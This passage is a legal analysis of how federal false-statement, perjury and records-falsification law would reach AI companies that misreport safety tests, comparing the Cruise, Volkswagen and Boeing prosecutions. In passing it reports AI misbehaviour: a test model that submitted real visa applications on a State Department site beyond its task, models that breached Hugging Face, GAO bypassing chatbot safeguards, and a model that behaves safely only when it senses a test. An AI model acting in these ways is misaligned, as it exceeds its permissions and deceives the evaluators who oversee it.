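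The false statement must be material, and in *United States v. Gaudin* (1995) the Supreme Court held that the jury must decide whether it is. The trial judge had told the jurors that false statements in federal mortgage paperwork were material as a matter of law, the same mistake that led to the reversal of Roger Hedgecock's perjury convictions in California. In a case about an AI model, lay jurors would have to decide whether a misreported test score could have influenced federal officials. The officials who received the report could testify about how they used it.

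To prove willfulness, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew lying was unlawful, but not that he or she had heard of § 1001. Government forms often carry a warning that cites the section, which makes this knowledge easier to prove. Prosecutors have five years from the date of the statement to bring a charge, according to *18 USC Section 1001 False Statements*, a guide by the defense firm Burnham & Gorokhov.

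### Which matters are federal

Two Supreme Court decisions from 1984 gave § 1001 most of its reach. In *United States v. Rodgers*, a man whose wife had left him falsely told the FBI that she had been kidnapped, and later falsely told the Secret Service that she was plotting to kill the President. The lower courts dismissed the charges because neither agency had the power to make a binding decision about anything he had told them. The Supreme Court disagreed. It read "jurisdiction" to include all of an agency's official, authorized functions, such as the FBI's investigation of kidnappings and the Secret Service's protection of the President. Nobody had required Rodgers to report anything, so the case is also good authority that a false voluntary report can violate § 1001.

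In *United States v. Yermian*, a defense contractor's employee left a mail fraud conviction off a security questionnaire and invented two past jobs. His employer sent the form to the Defense Department, and he argued that he had not known it would go there. The Court reinstated his false-statement conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he knew his answers were false, but not that he actually knew a federal agency would receive them.

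Congress has treated false statements made to it more leniently. Before 1996, 18 U.S.C. § 1001 covered matters within the jurisdiction of "any department or agency", according to the old text in Counsel Stack's *Statements or entries generally*. The Supreme Court held in *Hubbard v. United States* (1995) that a court is not a department or agency, and the next year Congress extended the statute to all three branches and added the word "materially".

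For the legislative branch, however, § 1001 covers only administrative matters, such as claims for payment and documents that the law requires people to submit to Congress, and investigations or reviews under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress. An AI executive who lies to a senator about a pending bill in casual conversation probably does not violate § 1001. The section also exempts what parties and their lawyers submit to a judge in a court case, although false sworn testimony there can still be perjury.

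### Half-truths and silence

Lower courts generally extend the *Bronston* rule, that a literally true answer is not perjury, to § 1001. The Supreme Court reached a similar result under a related statute in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson, a Chicago alderman, had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, a company collecting its debts for federal regulators billed him for about $269,000, including interest. He disputed the bill and said he had borrowed $110,000, the size of his first loan.

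A jury convicted Patrick Thompson under 18 U.S.C. § 1014, which prohibits false statements meant to influence certain financial institutions and agencies. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that § 1014 does not cover statements that are misleading but true. It sent the case back for the appeals court to consider whether a jury could have found his statements false.

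Section 1001 gives prosecutors more grounds for a charge than § 1014 does. It covers "fraudulent" statements as well as false ones, and fraud has traditionally included half-truths. It also has the concealment clause. Courts have not settled how far *Thompson* limits § 1001, but the officer who reported the test passed in May and left out the failure in March could not safely rely on literal truth as a defense.

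Concealment is a crime only if the person had a duty to disclose the fact. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a senior official at the General Services Administration had asked the agency's ethics officers whether he could join a lobbyist's golf trip to Scotland, but had not told them everything about the lobbyist's interest in the agency. The federal appeals court in Washington overturned his concealment convictions because asking for ethics advice was voluntary and no statute or regulation clearly required people who asked to disclose every relevant fact.

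A duty to disclose usually comes from a statute, a regulation or a government form that calls for the information. If a federal form requires "all test results", a company officer who omits a failed test risks prosecution. If an official has only invited the company to share whatever it thinks useful, the omission is probably lawful, unless the officer adds "these are all our results", which would be false.

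### Perjury, unsworn declarations and falsified records

A federal perjury charge over an unsworn report depends on 28 U.S.C. § 1746. That section lets a signed and dated declaration replace a sworn statement, but only where some federal law, rule or order requires or permits a sworn statement. An AI company could not make a voluntary blog post equivalent to testimony by adding the words "under penalty of perjury".

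Where prosecutors could charge either crime, a perjury charge gives them little extra. The maximum prison terms are ordinarily the same, and § 1001 has no two-witness rule. A form can also warn signers about § 1001, as Yermian's questionnaire did. A federal version of SB 1047's perjury clause would therefore have changed the law less than the California version would have, since California has no general false-statement offense as broad as § 1001.

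18 U.S.C. § 1519, part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, carries a harsher maximum penalty of 20 years in prison. It punishes anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record in order to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the "proper administration" of any matter within an agency's jurisdiction. The text does not mention materiality or willfulness, and it does not require that anyone send the record to the government. A team leader who rewrites a test log shortly before federal reviewers arrive may therefore have committed the crime before the company tells the reviewers anything.

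The section also covers records that someone falsifies in contemplation of a federal matter, so the team leader might be liable even for acting before an investigation opened. Prosecutors used the section in 2024 against Cruise, the robotaxi company, over a false report about a crash.

The Supreme Court has narrowed § 1519 once, in *Yates v. United States* (2015). It threw out the conviction of a fishing captain whose crew had dumped undersized fish, because the section's "tangible object" means something that records or preserves information. Test logs and saved conversations with a model clearly qualify. Deleting the model itself would be more contestable. Its parameters are not a record in the everyday sense, but a prosecutor could argue that the parameter file preserves information about what the model could do.

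### How prosecutors charge a company

Federal courts attribute an employee's crime to the company because a company cannot know or intend anything by itself. The Supreme Court approved this in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a case about illegal rebates that the railroad's managers had paid to a shipper. Under the modern rule, the employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The company can be guilty even if its written policies prohibited the conduct.

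An officer who lies to a federal agency to keep a profitable model on the market easily meets this test. An engineer who falsifies results to hide incompetence might not, because the lie would mainly benefit the engineer.

False-statement cases are harder when knowledge is divided among a company's employees. Suppose the testers know that the model failed, but the officer who reports that it passed sincerely believes so. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed jurors to add up what different employees knew when deciding whether a bank had knowingly failed to report large cash withdrawals. But a false-statement charge also requires a willful lie, and courts have been reluctant to find criminal intent by combining the states of mind of several innocent employees. In practice, the prosecutor would look for one employee who knew the truth and meant to deceive.

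An employee can be guilty under federal false-statement law without signing the report. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2, a person who willfully causes someone else to commit a prohibited act is punishable as if he or she had committed it directly. According to Counsel Stack's notes on § 1001, drafters dropped a separate reference to people "causing or procuring" false statements because § 2 already covered them. A team leader who fakes test results so that an honest officer will pass them to the government can therefore be guilty under federal law, but might escape liability under California's perjury chapter.

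Prosecutors also have discretion over whether to charge the company. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a task force that the Justice Department set up in October 2026 to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases, including corporate fraud cases. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The task force can ask local federal prosecutors to notify it before they seek charges. That should restrain an ambitious prosecutor acting alone, but it also brings charging decisions closer to the administration's political leaders.

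STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that the department followed this in December with guidance on judging companies' compliance programs, which emphasizes ongoing monitoring, independent testing and limits on what automated systems may do. A company that could show that it had real checks on its safety reports would have a better chance of avoiding a charge over one dishonest employee.

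### How AI companies inform the federal government

AI companies give federal officials information through many channels, and § 1001 does not apply equally to all of them. The table covers only false statements that are material and made knowingly and willfully.

| Channel | Does § 1001 cover a lie? | Can silence be a federal crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports under the Defense Production Act, 2024 | Yes | Yes, if the company willfully withheld a required report |
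| Answers to Federal Trade Commission demands | Yes | Yes, if the company hides something it has to produce |
| Registration of shares with the SEC | Yes | Yes, for facts that securities law requires |
| Voluntary model testing by the Commerce Department | Yes | Usually not |
| Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 | Yes | Usually not |
| Incident reports to federal agencies or the White House task force | Yes | Probably not, unless some other law requires the report |
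| Signing the September 2026 White House accord | Only if the signer never meant to keep the promise | No |
| Answers to a congressional committee's investigation | Yes | Usually not without a subpoena |
| Replies to individual members of Congress | Probably not | No |
| Public system cards | Usually not | Not by itself |
| Statements to private auditors | Only if connected to a federal matter | Usually not |
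| Reports to a state agency | Usually not | Usually not |

### Reports that the government requires

The closest federal equivalent to SB 1047's certifications was a reporting requirement that lasted about a year. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training, security and safety test results. The department was to do this under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilizing industry for national defense. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had begun compelling these reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

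These reports fell within a federal agency's jurisdiction, so § 1001 applied to false ones. The Defense Production Act separately punishes willful failure to provide required information with up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. A company with an alarming test result therefore risked a much shorter sentence for withholding its report than for falsifying it. The difference can be justified because a missing report at least alerts the agency that something is wrong.

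Revoking the order ended the reporting program, but people can still be prosecuted for false statements they made in earlier reports. The limitation period is five years, so prosecutors could still charge somebody in early 2029 over a false report from early 2024.

Some critics doubted that the Act allowed the government to demand safety reports from AI companies. Even if they were right, that would have been a weak defense for a company that lied in a report. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), a union officer had falsely denied links to the Communist Party in an affidavit required by federal labor law. The Supreme Court held that he could not defend himself by challenging the validity of that law, because a person can contest the government's right to ask a question without lying in response. A developer with doubts about the 2024 reports could have sued or refused to answer.

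The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has stronger tools than the Commerce Department's program had. Its formal civil demands require written answers under oath and sworn certificates for documents, so a false answer can be perjury as well as a false statement. The agency's statute also makes willful false statements in required reports a crime. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a report in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News based on Bloomberg's coverage, states that the FTC laid the groundwork for legal action against AI companies over product safety in the autumn of 2026. If the agency follows through, the companies' replies will probably be among the legally riskiest documents they have sent to the federal government.

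Companies that sell shares to the public face a broader duty. Anthropic filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026 for a planned public offering, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Section 1001 applies to such a filing, and the Securities Act separately makes it a crime to willfully omit a material fact that the law requires or that readers need to avoid being misled. The officer who mentions the test passed in May but not the failure in March would have a much weaker defense here than in a voluntary letter to the Commerce Department. The failure would still have to matter to investors, as a serious safety problem in a company's main product might well.

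### Voluntary testing before release

Most federal testing of AI models happens by agreement. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has signed voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to DWT (2026). The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

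Section 1001 covers companies' statements to the center even though the testing is voluntary. Evaluating models is one of the center's official functions, which is enough under *Rodgers* to bring the testing within its jurisdiction. If a company gave the center a version of its model with extra safeguards and described it as the version it was about to release, that description would be a false statement.

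The lie could be material even though the center cannot block a release, because a statement only has to be capable of influencing some federal decision. Officials make decisions about particular models. For example, the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Under the reasoning in *Safavian*, a company that says nothing to the center about a bad internal result has probably committed no crime, because taking part creates no general duty to disclose. If the agreement required the company to share such results, prosecutors could argue that it created a duty to disclose them, but a contract is a weaker basis for that duty than a statute or regulation.

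The center might not catch a lie. The Associated Press reports that it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. Its own tests can contradict a company's claims, but only if its staff have the time and access to run the right ones.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, added another voluntary process. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency's director decides whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

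A developer can decline to take part without breaking any law, but one that takes part will have to answer officials' questions truthfully. The Congressional Research Service expects those questions to be more probing than usual, covering model architecture, training data and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. A developer might understate its model's hacking ability to avoid the "covered" label. That lie would concern the question the agency was deciding, so its materiality would be easy to prove. The order's section on criminal enforcement concerns people who use AI to break into computers and does not mention developers' false reports, but § 1001 applies whether or not the order names it.

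### Incident reports

In 2026, federal officials started pressing AI companies to report what their models had done by accident. In one incident, Hoefer writes, Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a federal form, but the practice copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. The department processed none of them.

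Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the applications while the model was filing them, so the company does not appear to have knowingly made a false statement in them. A model is not a person who can commit a crime, and courts have not yet attributed a model's "knowledge" to its developer. Section 1001 could apply to the company's later account to the State Department, because employees who know the facts can lie about them. If they had counted 200 applications and reported only 20, the statute would have covered the report even if no law had required one.

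The harder legal issue is whether Anthropic could lawfully have kept quiet. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force Trump had created a few days earlier, responded by describing disclosure as a national security obligation. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the task force's statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has no statutory authority. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the officials did not discuss new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, on 15 October.

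Two days later the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, said in an interview that it was still considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies already had to report. Tam's *United States* lists incident reporting among the requirements in several bipartisan federal proposals, none of which had become law by late November. A prosecutor who charged a company with concealment for ignoring the task force would probably lose unless another law required the company to report that incident.

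Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that, as a result, companies decide for themselves how, when and what to report. A company can therefore avoid criminal risk by saying nothing, while one that reports voluntarily must at least be honest. Honest mistakes are not criminal, so the extra risk of reporting should be small, but a cautious lawyer may still advise saying as little as possible.

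To encourage reporting, the task force urged agencies in November to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News. As described, the proposal covers liability for the incidents themselves and does not appear to protect companies that falsify reports about them.

### The White House accord

Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They promised internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and breaking it is not a crime.

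Signing the accord could, in theory, have been a false statement, though it would be a poor starting point for a prosecution. A promise implies that the person intends to keep it, and in *United States v. Shah* (1995) a federal appeals court held that a promise can violate § 1001 if the person never meant to do so. The defendant had promised, in bidding for a federal contract, not to disclose his prices to competitors. Similarly, an executive who signed the accord while secretly planning to hire no auditor would have misrepresented that plan. A prosecutor would also have to show that the accord's broad wording, such as "robust internal controls", was definite enough to be false, and that a ceremony for a voluntary pledge was a matter within federal jurisdiction.

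Reports about whether a company has kept its promises are much riskier. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from December, states that the companies have committed to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and that their board committees should meet by 31 January 2027. Clayton helps to run a working group on the accord. If an executive falsely tells that group in February that the committee has met, the statement would be a federal crime, even though the accord itself is unenforceable. The claim is specific and easy to check, and the group could rely on it in advising the President.

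### Answers to Congress

Because § 1001 has exceptions for Congress, whether a lie in reply to a congressional letter violates the law depends partly on who sent the letter. In September 2026, members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how the company's models had breached the security of Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models (Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). If the subcommittee authorized the inquiry under Senate rules, a lie in OpenAI's reply would violate § 1001.

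Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman the next month, asking him to protect whistleblowers and keep a pause on the company's models in place until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Members writing on their own behalf lack a committee's authority, however many sign, so a false reply to that letter would probably fall outside the false-statement statute. The statute would cover the same false document if it were sent to a federal agency.

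The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs and investigates for Congress, is a less obvious example. Its investigators bypassed the safeguards of four AI chatbots in covert tests and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI then sent written responses describing their work on safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The exception covers a review under the authority of an "office of the Congress", so § 1001 very likely applies to those responses, and it would be a mistake for companies to treat them as public relations.

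### System cards, auditors and state agencies

A system card describes a new model's abilities and the tests it underwent, and the developer publishes it with the model. Publishing a false system card on a company website does not ordinarily violate § 1001, because addressing the public is not a matter within federal jurisdiction. The developer could still face a civil case for deceptive practices, or a wire fraud charge if it used the card to cheat customers or investors out of money.

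False-statement law can apply once the company uses the card in a federal matter. An officer who attaches it to an answer to the FTC, or sends it to the Commerce Department's testers as an accurate summary, is using a false document if the officer knows the results are wrong. Companies often answer officials by pointing to what they have already published, and doing so carelessly could turn misleading publicity into a false statement.

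The accord's private auditors work for the companies, and the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) has them report to a committee of the board. An employee's lie to such an auditor is not clearly within federal jurisdiction, but Yermian lost his case even though he had lied to his employer rather than to the Defense Department. If the company had arranged from the start to send the auditor's findings to the government, the lie could be part of a federal matter, even if the employee had not known about it. The link would be much weaker if the company decided to share the findings a year later. A law requiring auditors to file their reports with a federal agency would remove most of the doubt.

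Reports to a state agency usually fall outside § 1001 unless the federal government oversees the state program. In *United States v. Wright* (1993), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of an Oklahoma water official who had submitted made-up water-quality readings. Oklahoma enforced the drinking-water rules, but the Environmental Protection Agency kept the authority to step in. No comparable federal program covers California's AI laws.

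A lie to California about the Hugging Face attack would therefore be punishable under state law, though the same sentence could be a federal crime in a letter to the Senate subcommittee. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and sued the company in November. In the complaint, he accuses OpenAI of answering with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted documents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has been transparent and engaged constructively with his office. An incomplete answer like the one Bonta alleges is not a false statement, and the usual remedy is a court order to produce the rest.

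State law did not require a report either, because the attack fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to state officials cited in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. However, SB 53 allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of its own. If California does so, a developer that chooses the federal route will send its incident reports to a federal agency, and § 1001 will apply to them.

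## Prosecutions for false reports about product safety

Federal prosecutors have already charged a company over a false incident report about an AI system. The report, from General Motors' (GM) majority-owned robotaxi business Cruise, concerned a crash in San Francisco. Cruise admitted the charge in 2024 and paid a fine, and the Justice Department announced no charges against any individual. In two other product safety cases, prosecutors also charged employees, and won convictions at Volkswagen but not at Boeing.

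### Cruise's crash report

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

At the time, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required companies to report such crashes within a day. On its form, the agency asked for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise filed its report the next afternoon and a second one about a week later. Both described the collision but left out the dragging. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash.

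NHTSA knew about the dragging well before then, because Cruise had sent the agency a video. On a call with NHTSA the morning after the crash, Cruise employees tried to play the video, but the picture failed before it showed the dragging, and nobody on the call described what was missing. Cruise uploaded the full video at 1:40 that afternoon and filed the incomplete written report about an hour later.

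Sending the agency footage of the dragging did not make Cruise's written report accurate, and officials had to discover the most important fact themselves. Cruise could still have argued at a trial that a company determined to hide the dragging would be unlikely to send footage of it.

### What Cruise's employees knew

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, and Cruise (2024) published their findings in January. More than 100 employees, including some who briefed regulators on 3 October, had learned about the dragging beforehand.

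The paralegal who drafted the report to NHTSA said he was not one of them. He sent his draft for approval to the deputy general counsel, the communications director and his supervisor, a managing lawyer. The supervisor had been on the call with NHTSA and had messaged a colleague that the video "cut out before the vehicle started moving again". He expected the agency to ask about that part once it had the complete video. The reviewers changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

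The error in the second report was simpler. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, "in particular, any status on the ped". One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of the woman's medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and reported that there were no updates. No lawyer reviewed the filing.

The man who wrote the false account therefore seems not to have known the truth, though others did. A prosecutor could have tried to charge one of the reviewers with causing the false filing, but would have had to prove that the reviewer left out the dragging on purpose. Some employees told investigators that they thought the form asked only about the collision. Quinn Emanuel disagreed with that reading, and the words "post-crash details" make it hard to defend. But an employee who sincerely misread the form did not knowingly file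 a false report.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence "does not establish that Cruise leadership or employees sought to intentionally mislead" regulators. That conclusion deserves some caution because the firm worked for Cruise and GM and interviewed none of the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the investigators quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing of GM's.

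They also collected evidence that looks bad for Cruise. One employee texted that he had heard a colleague call it lucky that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had not noticed the dragging in its own meeting with the company. He later said he had not heard the remark himself, so a prosecutor would have needed to find someone who had.

Cruise's incident database showed which employees had opened the file on the crash, but not whether they had looked at the photographs in it. Any AI law that relies on document logs to show what an officer had read could have the same problem.

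### The agreement with prosecutors

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars in California, partly because the company had not disclosed that its car had moved with the woman underneath. In September 2024 Cruise reached a settlement with NHTSA and paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million. The agency asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed the first two reports. Cruise also amended four reports about other, minor crashes to add missing details about how its system had behaved.

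In November 2024, prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This is a crime under § 1519, the records section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Cruise settled the charge with a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps its promises. Cruise admitted the offense, paid a $500,000 fine, and agreed to set up a safety compliance program and report on it every year. If it breaks the agreement within three years, prosecutors can take the case to trial.

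The Justice Department attributed its leniency partly to Cruise's cooperation. The company had published its internal investigation, shared some confidential legal documents and made witnesses available. It also no longer employed the people it had identified as responsible. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives the following month.

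Because Cruise admitted the charge, no jury decided whether anyone there had meant to influence the investigation. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier. Prosecutors may have found better evidence, but Cruise also had a strong incentive to settle because the fine was small and a trial would have kept the crash in the news.

Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise far more than paying the federal government $2 million. American AI developers do not need a permit to release a model, so a developer that told a similar lie about a model might face only a fine.

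### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Carmakers must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that a new model meets emissions limits before they can sell it in the United States. Volkswagen's engineers could not make their diesel cars meet these limits and still perform as the company wanted, so they wrote software that recognized official tests and turned the emissions controls fully on during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

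In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads, and the next year they reported that these were much higher than in laboratory tests. Volkswagen gave regulators false technical explanations for more than a year before it admitted in September 2015 that the cars had software designed to cheat the tests. In March 2017 the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. It paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

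James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2016, cooperated with prosecutors, and received 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in Michigan, met California regulators in 2015 and concealed the reason for the discrepancy. He received seven years after pleading guilty to conspiracy and to violating the Clean Air Act, which has its own criminal penalty for false statements in documents the act requires.

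Neither man went to trial, so prosecutors never had to prove to a jury what the men knew, but they had strong evidence. Software that recognizes a government test has to be written deliberately, and Liang could describe firsthand how his colleagues had designed it. Employees had also deleted thousands of documents shortly before the company confessed, which led to the obstruction charge.

An AI lab's intent would be harder to infer this way. A model might refuse to help with a biological weapon when it is probably being tested, but help an ordinary user who asks the same question. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test detector deliberately, but a model can pick up this behavior in training without anyone intending it. A prosecutor would need evidence that somebody at the lab had trained the model to do this, or had discovered the behavior and then reported the test results as typical.

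American prosecutors could not bring several other suspects to trial. They charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but Germany does not ordinarily extradite its citizens to the United States. In May 2025, about 17 years after Volkswagen first misled American regulators, a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

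### Boeing and its pilot

Boeing's case concerned the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software on the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide how much extra training pilots would need for the new plane, and Boeing wanted as little as possible. The FAA left MCAS out of its final report on training in July 2017, so American airlines' pilot manuals didn't mention it. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor activated the software on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

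In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA and accepted a deferred prosecution agreement that included a $243.6 million fine. The agreement explicitly cleared Boeing's senior management.

Later that year a grand jury indicted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* explains that he was responsible for giving the FAA's training evaluators accurate information. The indictment alleged that he discovered an important change to MCAS in November 2016 and hid it from them. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four of wire fraud, rather than under § 1001, on the theory that his deception had also cheated airlines out of money. The court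 dismissed the two aircraft parts counts before trial, FlightGlobal reported.

The best-known evidence was a message that Forkner sent a colleague after an odd session in a flight simulator. "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," he wrote. This reads as a confession only to an earlier mistake. To convict him, the jury had to believe that after the session he understood the software had changed and deliberately kept quiet about it.

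AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* describes Forkner's defense. A Boeing test pilot testified that the simulator had malfunctioned, that Forkner had reported the fault at the time, and that MCAS could not actually have activated in those conditions. A senior Boeing engineer testified that Forkner had later phoned him to ask whether MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that he had confirmed it did, but there was no email, text or memo about the call. The defense also showed that Boeing's engineers had kept sending Forkner's group a document with the old description of the software.

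His FAA counterpart told the jury, "He lied." The trial took less than four days, and on 23 March 2022 the jury acquitted him within two hours of the end of the evidence. *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), a presentation by his lawyers, Gerger Hennessy Martin, also claims that the FAA already knew about the change, which would have made it harder to prove he deceived the agency.

The company's case lasted several years longer. In January 2024, two days before Boeing's agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, according to a post by the victims' families' lawyer on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Prosecutors then decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In 2025, under the Trump administration, the Justice Department withdrew its demand for a guilty plea and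 asked him to dismiss the charge.

In exchange, Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion, including a new $243.6 million fine. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). He held that he had no authority to refuse. An appeals court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and declined to rehear the case two months later.

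WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors had defended the deal by arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing. Their fear was reasonable after Forkner's acquittal, even though the company had already admitted the deception. Under the rule that makes a company responsible for its employees' crimes, prosecutors would have had to convince a new jury that someone at Boeing had meant to deceive the FAA.

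| | Cruise | Volkswagen | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main charges | Providing a false record to influence a federal investigation | Conspiracy, obstruction of justice, importing goods by false statements | Conspiracy to defraud the United States; wire fraud for the pilot |
| Evidence of knowledge | More than 100 employees knew, but the report's author said he did not | Software designed to detect tests, and an engineer who cooperated | An ambiguous message and a phone call with no written record |
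| Result for the company | Admission, $500,000 fine, deferred prosecution | Guilty plea, $2.8 billion fine | Admission and large payments, then dismissal |
| Result for individuals | No charges announced | Prison terms of 40 months and seven years in the United States, and convictions in Germany | One pilot charged and acquitted |
| Time from the false report or alleged lie | 13 months | About nine years to the company's guilty plea | Over five years to the acquittal, nine to the dismissal |

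Cruise's case was probably quick because the facts were simple. Anyone could compare a short written report with a 45-second video.

### Accusations against AI developers

Inquiries into the Hugging Face breach led the California attorney general to claim in a lawsuit that OpenAI gave his office an incomplete response. OpenAI disputes the claim.

Even if true, the allegation describes withholding rather than lying, unless someone at OpenAI also claimed the response was complete while knowing it was not. Cruise, by contrast, filed its report as the full account that NHTSA's form required.

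The Senate subcommittee that wrote to Sam Altman about the breach asked him questions but did not accuse him of making a false statement. Complaints under SB 53 can lead to civil penalties but not to a criminal conviction.

### What it would take to convict an AI lab officer

Suppose again that a company's tests show its model giving useful help with a biological weapon, and that an officer tells a federal agency it gave none. A prosecutor's most valuable evidence would be something that mentions the result and that the officer wrote before filing the report. Proof that the testing team knew would not be enough, as Cruise's case suggests, and neither would an email that the officer might never have opened. The officer's reply to that email would be much stronger evidence.

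The prosecutor would also have to show that the officer believed the result. Forkner's lawyers could blame a faulty simulator, and an officer's lawyers could similarly blame a faulty AI test. The staff may have tested the wrong version of the model, or the scoring software may have marked harmless answers as dangerous. An officer who had joked in a message about misleading the regulator could claim to have learned later that the test was broken. The prosecutor would therefore want records showing that the testers had repeated the test, got the same result and told the officer. An order to fix the problem quietly in the next version would be even stronger evidence that the officer believed it was real.

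A cooperative insider would help prosecutors, especially one who had taken part in the deception, as Liang had. But Boeing's engineer was also an insider, and his account of a phone call did not convince the jury without a written record. AI companies do much of their work in chat channels and shared documents, so written records may well exist unless employees learn to discuss bad results only in person.

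The wording of the agency's question also matters. NHTSA's form specifically asked for post-crash details, yet Cruise's employees still argued about what it covered. An AI company invited to share "relevant safety information" could defend almost any omission. A form that asked for every test in which the model gave useful help with a weapon would make it much harder for an officer to claim a misunderstanding.

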